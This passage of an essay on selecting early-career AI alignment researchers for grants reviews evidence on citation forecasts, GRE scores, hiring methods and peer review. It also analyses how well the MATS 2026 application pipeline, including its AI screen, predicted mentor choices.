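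Funders pay for papers that don't exist yet, and these are the hardest to forecast. In *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, Mazloumian (2012) could accurately predict future citations to papers that scientists had already published, but hardly any of the citations to their later work. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* found that junior staff at the University of Nevada, Reno, who went on to succeed had started with an average h-index of 12.0, compared with 10.7 for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. A recent review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), calls the reliability of such forecasts for early-career researchers "nearly nonexistent". That is slightly too strong, since Penner and colleagues found a weak relation among people with several years of papers, but this is little help in judging applicants who have one paper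 or none.

### When the best paper comes

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It found that a physicist's most-cited paper, counting citations ten years after publication, was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Most scientists publish their best paper in the first half of their career only because of how many papers they write at each stage. If someone will write 50 papers, the chance that the best is among the first three is only 6%. An undistinguished start is therefore a poor predictor of how good a person's best work will be.

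The same study found lasting differences between scientists. It models a paper's impact as *Q* × *p*, where *p* is the luck of the project and *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays roughly constant. Sinatra and colleagues estimated that, on a logarithmic scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and *Q* a variance of 0.21, so *Q* accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the impact of single papers. Averaging over more papers cancels some of the luck. The average of *n* papers measures *Q* with a reliability of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93/*n*), which is 0.40 for three papers and 0.82 for twenty. Sinatra and colleagues likewise estimated that the error in *Q* falls below 10% after about 20 papers. Few newcomers to any field have written that many, and funders can't wait ten years for the citations to accumulate.

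It is also unclear what *Q* measures. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that highly cited papers could cluster in a few careers without any differences in talent, if scientists pick some papers at random and copy references from them. Sinatra and colleagues say that *Q* may reflect someone's education or institution. Careers are also less even than a constant *Q* implies. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that people have periods when their work has more impact than usual, so a strong result from last year may deserve more weight than one from five years ago.

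### Famous co-authors

Newcomers with few papers may still have worked with someone well known. In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics, all of whom had kept publishing for 20 years. They tested whether writing a paper with someone in the most-cited 5% of the discipline, within three years of a first publication, predicted being in that 5% in the twentieth year of a career. About a quarter of the researchers were in the top 5% by then, which shows how select the sample was.

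Li and colleagues compared researchers who had few early citations, matching them on similar institutions, paper counts and citation counts. Those with a top co-author later received more citations than those without, from 15% more in neuroscience to 38% more in physics, excluding citations to their early papers. In a separate analysis of who reached the top 5%, the odds ratios for having a top co-author were 1.14 to 1.19. An odds ratio of 1.19 would raise a 25% chance of success to about 28%, so having a top co-author is a weak predictor once a funder knows the rest of the record.

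As in Ma and colleagues' comparison of mentors, leading scientists may have picked the most promising juniors to work with, so the co-authorship may not have caused the juniors' later success. Li and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, though they think the collaboration itself is the more plausible explanation.

Studies that start from prominent researchers are even less useful. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) found that over 95% of the prominent researchers in its sample had at least one of four advantages in their first five years, such as a post at a top-25 university or a paper in a top-five journal. But many people who never became prominent also had these advantages. If, for example, 95 of 100 prominent researchers and 3,000 of 10,000 others had at least one, only about 3% of the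 people with an advantage would become prominent.

### Grades, test scores and references

Doctoral admissions are closer to the funder's problem, because most applicants have published little. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O’Connell and Cook, 2017) examined 280 students who entered biomedical doctoral programmes at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. It compared their applications with the number of papers each student later published as first author, usually the person who did most of the work. It found no relation between the number of papers and undergraduate grades, months of earlier research, interviewers' ratings or scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants.

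References were the exception. UNC asked three referees to rate each applicant on a five-point scale from "Exceptional" to "Below Average". The 78 highest-rated students later published an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.1 for students in the two weakest groups. Publication counts overlapped a great deal between groups, and the ratings did not predict who finished the degree or how quickly. References may have predicted publications better than interviews because referees had watched applicants do research for months, while interviewers had met them for only half an hour.

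*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that GRE scores did not predict which Vanderbilt University students would finish a doctorate or publish more first-author papers. The study included only students whom a selective university had admitted, so it would be risky to conclude from it that the test predicts nothing.

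### Why a good test can look useless

Suppose the invented funder tests all 600 applicants, and the scores correlate at 0.5 with the quality of their research three years later, which would be an excellent result. If the funder keeps only the 150 highest scorers and later checks the test on them alone, it will find a correlation of only about 0.27. The test is as good as before, but their scores vary less than those of all 600, so luck, mentors and everything else the test doesn't measure account for a larger share of the differences in their research quality. Statisticians call this range restriction.

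The correlation in the selected group depends on *u*, the spread (standard deviation) of scores in that group divided by the spread in the whole pool. For the top quarter of a normal distribution, *u* is about 0.49. A correlation *r* in the whole pool becomes *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) in the selected group, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.27. The share of variation that the test accounts for falls from 25% to about 7%.

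If the funder gave its 40 grants to the top 40 scorers, the correlation among grantees would be about 0.22. In a group of 40, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the funder would have roughly a three-in-four chance of finding no significant relation. If it then stopped selecting by test score, it would start funding people from the bottom three-quarters of the pool, even though its check had included none of them.

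Selecting on several criteria at once can distort the results further. A committee that admits someone with poor grades usually does so because another part of the application, such as the references, is outstanding. Among the people it admits, poor grades therefore tend to go with other strengths, so grades may seem not to matter, or good grades may even seem to predict lower output.

*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that studies dismissing the GRE include too few people with low scores. In one of those studies, men who left science doctorates averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative test and men who finished averaged 723, but almost nobody in the sample had a low score. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled many earlier studies. The verbal and quantitative tests each correlated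 at 0.24 with first-year graduate grades. After corrections for range restriction and measurement error, the correlations were 0.34 for the verbal test and 0.38 for the quantitative test. These figures are for predicting grades, which don't measure how good a student's research is.

Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, avoided this problem by studying a Vanderbilt programme for underrepresented students that had ignored GRE scores in admissions. Its students' scores ran from the 1st percentile to the 91st. Its graduates published about as many papers as students admitted to the university in the usual way, which is good evidence that low scorers with strong applications can succeed. But the sample of 28 graduates is too small to support the paper's further claim that the data rule out even a mild relation between scores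 and results. A quantitative score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more papers, with a margin of error from 5% fewer to 39% more. At the top of that range, a score 60 points higher would mean 2.7 times as many papers.

Range restriction does not explain every weak result. The UNC students' quantitative percentiles had a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 29 for all test-takers. If scores correlated at 0.3 with later papers among all test-takers, the correlation among the students would be about 0.18, which a sample of 280 would probably have been large enough to detect. If the correlation among all test-takers were only 0.15, the study would probably have missed it. The evidence suggests that the GRE does not strongly predict biomedical research output, though it may predict it weakly.

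### Hiring methods

Employers have tested a much wider range of selection methods than universities have, usually by how well they predict job performance. Schmidt and Hunter's standard 1998 summary adjusted its correlations upwards for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that many of these adjustments were far too large. The adjustments were based mostly on studies that tested applicants and then followed those hired, but about 80% of the studies they were applied to had tested existing employees, few of whom had been hired on the basis of that test.

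The table gives both sets of estimates from the follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Validity varies between jobs and employers, and it should exceed the figure in the last column in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
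| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | –0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | –0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job. If the funder picked the top 150 of its 600 applicants with a method of validity 0.42, their later performance would average about 0.53 standard deviations above the whole pool's. With a validity of 0.19, the figure for unstructured interviews, the gain would be 0.24. The UNC interviews were half-hour conversations, so it is not surprising that they didn't predict papers.

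Researchers mostly disagree about how large the correction should be. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that employees' scores on cognitive tests typically have only about 70% of the spread of applicants' scores, even though many of the employees were not hired on those tests. The simplest correction for this would raise the estimate for cognitive tests from 0.31 to about 0.42. Sackett and colleagues have instead lowered their estimate, most recently to 0.23. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) continue the debate in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

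A funder can act before the outcome is known, because structured interviews predict well in both sets of estimates and years of experience predict poorly. Combining methods also helps. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common predictors and got 0.47 with their own estimates and 0.51 with the older ones.

### Who will succeed and whom a grant will help

Every study so far is about predicting who will do well. A funder also needs to know who will do better because of the grant, and these may be different people.

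The researchers most likely to succeed may not be the ones a grant would help most. Li and colleagues found that researchers in the top tenth of their peers for early citations, number of papers and institutional prestige had a better than 75% chance of becoming top scientists, and that having a famous co-author made no difference. Researchers in the top tenth on none of these measures had a 15.7% chance without a famous co-author and a 27.2% chance with one. As an illustration, if a grant had the same effect as a famous co-author and the whole difference were causal, forty grants to the first group would be followed by about 30 successes, all of which would have happened without the money. Forty grants to the second group would be followed by about 11 successes, including four or five that would not have happened otherwise.

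A funder that judged itself by its grantees' careers would prefer applicants who would succeed without a grant, and its predictions would become more accurate as the effect of its grants fell to zero. Choosing weak applicants instead would not help, because someone who would fail even with a grant gains nothing from it. The applicants worth finding have a good chance of success with support and a much worse one without it, or would otherwise start useful work a year later. Reviewers could forecast each applicant's output with and without the grant, and rank applicants by the difference.

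The second forecast is harder to make, and none of the evidence on admissions or hiring shows whether people can make it well. Some of the relevant information is easy to collect, such as the applicant's savings, other offers and current job. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate their need, so a funder should trust facts it can check, such as a competing offer letter, more than statements about what they would do without the grant. Comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one gives better evidence of how much grants help.

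### What carries over to alignment

The citation formulas are almost useless for assessing newcomers to alignment. Two of the five inputs to the h-index formula depend on which journals published someone's work, but the most common publication among MATS's early alumni was a post on LessWrong. A physicist who moves into alignment may have a long record in physics, but Sinatra and colleagues did not test whether *Q* stays stable when a researcher changes fields. Simple paper counts can also mislead. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) covers more than 100,000 early-career researchers in engineering, chemistry, materials and earth science who began publishing between 1996 and 2020. They have been publishing more papers, but their output has not risen once each paper's credit is divided among its co-authors. An applicant with five papers from large teams may therefore have done less than one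 who wrote a single paper alone.

Extra months of earlier research experience did not help the UNC students, which is a reason not to require two years of research from applicants. But nearly all of the students had done some research, so the study cannot show whether a first project matters. It may matter a lot, because people learn from it whether they like research, and Sempere's results also suggest that it does.

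Work samples and structured interviews should carry over better, because they test the work directly and do not depend on journals or citations. Their content has to change for applicants who have not yet trained. Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job knowledge tests do not suit entry-level jobs that people learn after being hired, and they could not tell whether structured interviews predict as well for inexperienced candidates. A test of alignment knowledge would mostly reward applicants who already had time to read about it. For an upskilling grant, it would be fairer to give everyone the same unfamiliar result and ask what could be wrong with it and which experiment they would run next.

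References are also promising, although a career changer's former managers may never have seen them do research. A manager can still say whether someone tracked down a fault that others had given up on, or dropped a favourite idea when the data contradicted it. Hall and colleagues noticed that nearly all letters were positive and that the useful information was in which of several favourable ratings the referee chose. A funder could copy UNC's scale and also ask how many people the referee is comparing the applicant with. It should not reject people merely because they lack a well-known referee, since that would favour applicants who already had access to the field, and those applicants may need the grant least.

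## Screening applications

The hypothetical funder has to cut 600 applications to 150 before reviewing any of them closely. MATS faced a similar task with the roughly 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort. MATS (2026) drew on five cohorts to examine how well the process worked.

The website doesn't name an author, but it almost certainly comes from MATS staff. Whoever wrote it had the applicants' records and the mentors' ratings of fellows, and attributed some of the data processing to "Sanyu". MATS's staff page lists someone of that name as running the application process. The technical notes also mention a file of the kind people use to instruct Anthropic's coding agent, so AI probably did much of the work. Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are more reliable.

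### From 2,200 applications to 120 offers

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then graded the rest against a rubric. Most people applied to the empirical track, for research based on experiments. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives its formula:

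score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience relates directly to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. The final score runs from 0 to 4. About 600 of the highest scorers then applied to particular mentors, who reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list.

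The relevance multiplier strongly affects people changing careers. Suppose two applicants get 3 on every criterion, but one has done alignment experiments and the other has studied coral reefs. The first scores 3.0 and the second 2.4, slightly below the shortlist's average of 2.46. This discount may suit a mentor who needs help with a project starting next month. A funder that wants to bring people in from other fields should use a milder one or none.

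The other weights hardly matter. MATS chose them by judgement, and *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* reports that weighting the five skills equally predicted mentors' choices just as well. Weights fitted to the data did slightly better, but they would probably do worse on a new group of applicants. A funder can therefore use a simple average and spend the time deciding what to grade.

### Did mentors want the people with high scores?

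MATS judged the score mainly by how well it predicted whether at least one mentor would rank the applicant. Such predictions are usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. The table divides the applicants into fifths by score.

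| Score | Share who reached the mentors | Share whom mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 2.7% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8.4% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% |

The AUC of 0.82 overstates how well the score predicts which applicants mentors will rank, because mentors could not rank applicants whom the score had already screened out. Among the 791 applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68, meaning that a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about two times out of three. This figure probably understates how well the score would work across the whole pool, because the applicants who reached the mentors had a narrower range of scores, but it is the fairer one to quote.

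MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting roughly the lowest-scoring 30 to 40% of the shortlist on the grounds that mentors almost never choose them, but the table on the same page contradicts this. Mentors ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth, 7% in the next, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. A cut at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked. Some of the 32 may have reached mentors by special routes that did not depend on the score, but that is little reason to close those routes.

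One of these routes involved Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 of his trainees who had also applied to MATS in the usual way. Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed the second stage of screening, and eight of the 14 who failed it. The numbers are tiny, and Nanda probably chose most of the eight himself. Still, once a researcher had worked with these trainees, their application scores seem to have made no difference to whether mentors wanted them.

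MATS also advanced 14 people because they had excelled on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. MATS counts this as a clear success, but we can learn almost nothing about coding tests from this comparison, because the coders had an average score of 2.55, which is above the average for the whole shortlist, while the lowest scorers averaged 0.06.

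### The AI screen

The language model also produced a recommendation for each mentor on whether to advance or reject each applicant. In *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, MATS compares these recommendations with mentors' decisions on 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a mentor's stream. Mentors ranked the applicant in only 6 of the 803 pairings where the recommendation was to reject.

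The model had few chances to be wrong, which weakens MATS's claim that its rejections were highly accurate. It advised advancing 98% of the applicants mentors chose, but it gave that advice in 91% of all pairings, so random advice at the same rate would have matched about 91% of the mentors' choices. Mentors saw the advice before they chose, which may have made them less likely to pick people the model rejected. Three of the six mistakes came from a single stream, where the model had rejected only 11 applicants. It is also unknown how many good applicants the model removed at the start, because mentors never saw them.

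The main argument for AI grading is that it saves time. At one university, a coordinator who started from AI-graded applications took about four hours to choose a shortlist for a summer research programme. Recruiting human graders, training them and reconciling their scores had taken weeks. In that trial, grades from different AI models differed most for the weaker applications. This is a reason to use AI only for the obvious rejections and have a person read applications near the cutoff.

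### What predicted performance in the programme

Mentors' rankings are also forecasts of how applicants will perform. Later performance is better evidence, but by May nobody had rated the summer 2026 fellows, so the AI-graded score had not yet been checked against their performance. MATS did have mentors' ratings for earlier cohorts, which it had selected partly with a standard coding test.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but did not predict mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Its correlations with those ratings were –0.11, –0.18 and 0.02. Together they average about –0.09, with a margin of error from roughly –0.23 to 0.05.

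Range restriction explains part of this, since MATS had used the test to choose these fellows. The test may still weakly predict performance among all applicants, and it could identify those who can't program at all. But after three cohorts without a clear positive result, MATS is right to want to drop it or give it less weight.

*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested all the available features, including education, technical background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence and publication record. Together, the features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The written summary says they explain less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher than that.

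However, these figures are too high, because MATS fitted each model and measured its success on the same fellows. The models for the two later cohorts used at least seven features to explain the ratings of 67 and 55 people. Seven random features would have explained about 11% and 13% of the variation in those ratings by chance. The standard correction lowers the three results to at most about 2%, 26% and 15%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.4. Range restriction has the opposite effect, so applications could predict more than 25% of the variation in a full pool. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a careful screen.

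Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect target, partly because mentors helped choose the people they rated and a single overall impression seems to drive most of their scores. Another part of the analysis, *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, uses publication after the program as the outcome instead. The features predicted it with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but these are again fits to small samples (21 to 87 fellows), and the margins of error run from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. Reviewers' scores for the applicant's publication record contributed most in the two cohorts that had them. People who have published tend to publish again, which agrees with Sempere's finding that grantees did better at work they had done before.

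References seem to predict selection much better than performance. *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found a smaller difference among 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. Those with such a referee had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the rest, and knowing about the referee added no predictive value beyond the reviewers' scores.

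MATS compared referees by where they worked, whereas the University of North Carolina study found that how strongly referees rated a student predicted the student's later papers. A funder should consider what the referee thinks of the applicant and largely ignore where the referee works.

MATS could also check its AI-graded score against a test it did not design. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly run one MATS stream, give its applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 (margin of error –0.17 to 0.26) between the AI-graded score and test results among the 87 people who completed the test. They had all passed several earlier cuts, so the result is a warning about using the score to choose among strong applicants, but not evidence that the score fails to remove weak ones.

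### A test of research judgement

The most promising item in MATS's process was a test of "research taste", in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who nearly met them and 12% of those who fell below. The test's AUC was 0.63 among the 393 people who took it, about the same as the score's. But the test and the score were almost uncorrelated, so the test measures something the score misses. MATS estimates that adding the test, or just its first part, to the score would raise the AUC by about 0.05, though the gain could be zero.

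Nobody has yet checked whether people who do well on this test later get good ratings, a check that the coding test failed. The test is also easy to cheat on. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI, and their average mark was 64.2, compared with 64.4 for the highest tier. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, but a funder selecting on marks alone would have put the group near the top.

Returning applicants also did well. About a quarter of the 2026 pool had applied before, and *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. MATS thinks most of this advantage came from passing the early stages more often. But among applicants who reached the mentors, 25.9% of returning applicants were ranked, compared with 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups had nearly the same average score. Some returning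 applicants may have improved since their first attempt, and others may have come close the first time and so had reason to try again. Either way, a funder should let rejected applicants reapply and ask what they have done since.

### Scores for student fellowships

Two effective altruism student groups have published smaller tests of how they selected people for their fellowships, which are introductory discussion courses. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

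Interviewers for Yale EA's fellowship scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six scales. The organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in later became extremely active, so they checked whether interview scores predicted fellows' later involvement. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, by Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside, reports correlations of –0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and –0.07 in four cohorts.

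Commenters replied that range restriction could explain this, because the study included only people Yale had admitted. The organisers answered that the correlations were no better in the spring rounds, when they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. The larger problem is that each cohort had at most 17 fellows, so the margins of error were wide (from –0.37 to 0.69 in autumn 2019, for example). The study therefore can't distinguish a useless interview from a very good one.

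The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) repeated the exercise and found that application scores explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance. LSE's total scores did not predict involvement with the group either, so the two studies agree where they measured roughly the same thing. Their results differ because LSE also measured how well fellows contributed to discussions. The interview predicted this, but none of the reviewers' scores for the written answers did, including those for evidence of altruism, career prospects and open-mindedness.

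LSE's interviews were group discussions like the ones fellows would have every week, so they served as a work sample. This fits the evidence from hiring. But the sample was small, and facilitators judged both the interviews and the later discussions, so they may have favored the same people both times. Neither study measured how well people did research, but they still give reason to doubt that written answers about character are worth the time to score.

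### When applicants learn what reviewers want

A measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to aim for it (often called Goodhart's law). Kidd and critics of MATS argued about this in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wrote that MATS's standard had risen with every cohort. Its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. One critic thought the typical participant had obviously got worse, and claimed that half of participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The critic saw the falling acceptance rate as a sign of more pressure to game the selection, not as evidence of quality.

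A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts said the later group had fewer very weak people but also fewer who were really impressive, and that most of its members did worry about existential risk. Another commenter suggested that people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first few cohorts, leaving fewer of them for later cohorts to recruit, which would explain the difference without gaming.

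The May 2026 analysis undermines part of Kidd's case, because mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. These ratings don't prove the critic right either, because the mentors changed and may have judged fellows against rising expectations. The coding scores Kidd cited don't predict ratings, so they are poor evidence of better researchers. A low acceptance rate mostly shows that many people applied.

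MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched its own order. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 15.1% of people in the highest fifth on this question and 3.8% of those in the lowest. This is a good result for such a simple question, but anyone can learn the expected order in a few minutes and copy it, and an honest applicant with an unusual view loses marks. The number of kinds of AI safety activity people listed, such as courses and programmes, barely predicted whether mentors ranked them (AUC 0.53).

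### Applications written by AI

AI has made imitation much easier. MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. According to *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants. The rate varied by question, from 7% for one of the writing samples to about half for the questions on technical governance.

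Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risk was flagged as AI-written, and 9.7% of those whose explanation appeared to be their own. MATS can't tell whether reviewers marked AI-written answers down or the answers were worse. Rejecting everyone with a flagged explanation would have removed about 22 people whom mentors wanted. Detectors also make mistakes, and MATS notes the risk to non-native English speakers who use AI to polish their writing. A detector is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to follow up than for rejecting people.

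Better evidence on how AI affects written applications comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 it gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a cover letter for a specific job in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied over 5 million letters from before and after. Before the tool arrived, letters that closely matched the job description were more likely to get a reply from the employer. Afterwards, this correlation fell by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the match differently on the same website and found a similar decline.

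The tool helped the weakest writers most, so it narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. Employers then gave more weight to workers' ratings from past jobs, and the correlation between those ratings and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring or in the share of jobs completed, at least over the first few months. But they point out that relying on past work favours established workers over newcomers. Track records are therefore a poor substitute when all of a funder's applicants are newcomers.

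Portfolios are also unreliable. Willison (2026) quotes an employer, Tom MacWright, who had begun to receive AI-written applications that linked to AI-generated portfolio sites and programming projects. MacWright complained that he learned nothing about the applicants except which tools they used. Because a project's code is now weak evidence that the applicant understands it, funders can learn much more by discussing the project with the applicant, who has to explain why they chose one experiment over another and what they would do if the main result turned out to be wrong.

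### What a cut from 600 to 150 is worth

Choosing the 150 highest-scoring applicants out of 600 raises average later performance by 0.38 standard deviations if the correlation between score and performance is 0.3, and by 0.64 if it is 0.5. These figures assume, as is usual, that scores and later performance follow a normal distribution. The top quarter of applicants then score 1.27 standard deviations above average, and multiplying 1.27 by the correlation gives the gain in performance.

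If most of the value comes from a few people, the funder should also ask how many of the best applicants pass the screen. The table shows this for the six applicants out of 600 who would later perform best (the top 1%), and includes a less strict screen for comparison.

| Correlation with later performance | Average gain, keeping 150 | Top 1% kept | Average gain, keeping 300 | Top 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
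| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 55% | 0.24 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 77% | 0.40 | 94% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the cut to 150 loses nearly half of the best applicants before anyone has read their work properly, while keeping 300 loses only one in five. At ten minutes an application, one person could read all 300 in 50 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs about $5,000, or 0.2% of the $2.4 million budget. The funder should therefore let an AI grader remove at most half of the pool, and have someone who knows the field choose the 150 from the rest.

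The funder also needs to check the applications it screens out. It could add 50 randomly chosen rejected applications to the full review without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers would fund several of them, the screen is too harsh. If they would fund none, up to about 6% of all rejected applicants could still be worth funding, so the funder should repeat the check every round.

### What to ask for and what to drop

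The application should ask for one finished piece of work, even a small one, and a short account of a wrong decision the applicant made while doing it. The work need not be about alignment, so a class project or a repair to someone else's software would do. The application should also ask for a referee who has watched the applicant solve problems, to rate them on the five-point scale from North Carolina, and for checkable facts about what the applicant will do without the grant. Returning applicants can add a paragraph on what has changed.

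Applicants who pass the first cut should get a short test of research judgement, using a result none of them has seen. The test is best done live, in a fifteen-minute call with the same questions for everyone. Calls with 300 people would take 75 hours, so a funder with less staff time could give the test in writing and call only applicants who are near the cut or whose answers look AI-written. The application form should state what AI use is acceptable. The simplest rule is to allow AI for research and correcting language, but require that the reasoning be the applicant's own and warn that reviewers may ask about it.

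The funder can drop most other parts of the application. A general coding test takes applicants hours and didn't predict performance at MATS. The number of courses applicants have taken and how long they have been interested in AI safety predict very little, and a question that asks them to rank risks in an approved order favors people who already know that order. The funder should also drop the long statement of motivation. A long form may select for keen people, as one of Yale's commenters observed, but the keenest applicants would often have entered the field anyway.

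## How far expert reviewers agree, and whether their scores predict results

The invented funder now has 150 applications and money for 40. Funders usually choose by peer review, in which several experts score each application and sometimes meet to discuss it. Researchers have tested peer review by giving the same work to separate groups of reviewers, and by comparing reviewers' scores with what the projects later produced.

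### Giving the same work to different reviewers

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the classic test of whether reviewers agree in 1981. They sent new reviewers 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded. In each field, they ranked the proposals once by the original scores and once by the new ones. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Random scores would have put half the proposals in that position, so the researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about equally on its merits and on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

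Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, considered this wording too dramatic. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, and counting reversals adds no information to those correlations. NSF also funded about 36 to 41% of new proposals in these fields, rather than half. Harnad was right about the wording, but with a correlation of 0.6, the outcome for many applicants still depends on who reviews their proposal.

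Cole, one of the original researchers, argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that scientists in every discipline agree very little about work at the frontier, so funders will inevitably reject many worthwhile proposals. He didn't blame biased reviewers or the review system. If he is right, alignment should be harder to review than most fields, because its researchers still disagree about which problems matter.

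Machine learning is the established field closest to AI alignment, and NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, has twice tested whether two committees would accept the same papers. In 2014 it gave about 10% of submissions to both committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers from 2021. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, compared with 35% if both had accepted the same share at random. Each committee again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Some authors wrote detailed replies only to the committee that already favored their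 paper, which may have affected the result slightly.

The 2021 committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Senior reviewers were later shown the other committee's reviews of disputed papers. In 48% of their answers they called the paper borderline, in 45% they said their own committee had been right, and in only 7% they said the other committee had been right.

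*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews at another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. Its simulated committees of three reviewers disagreed about as often as the real NeurIPS committees did in 2021, which suggests that the level of disagreement at NeurIPS is not unusual.

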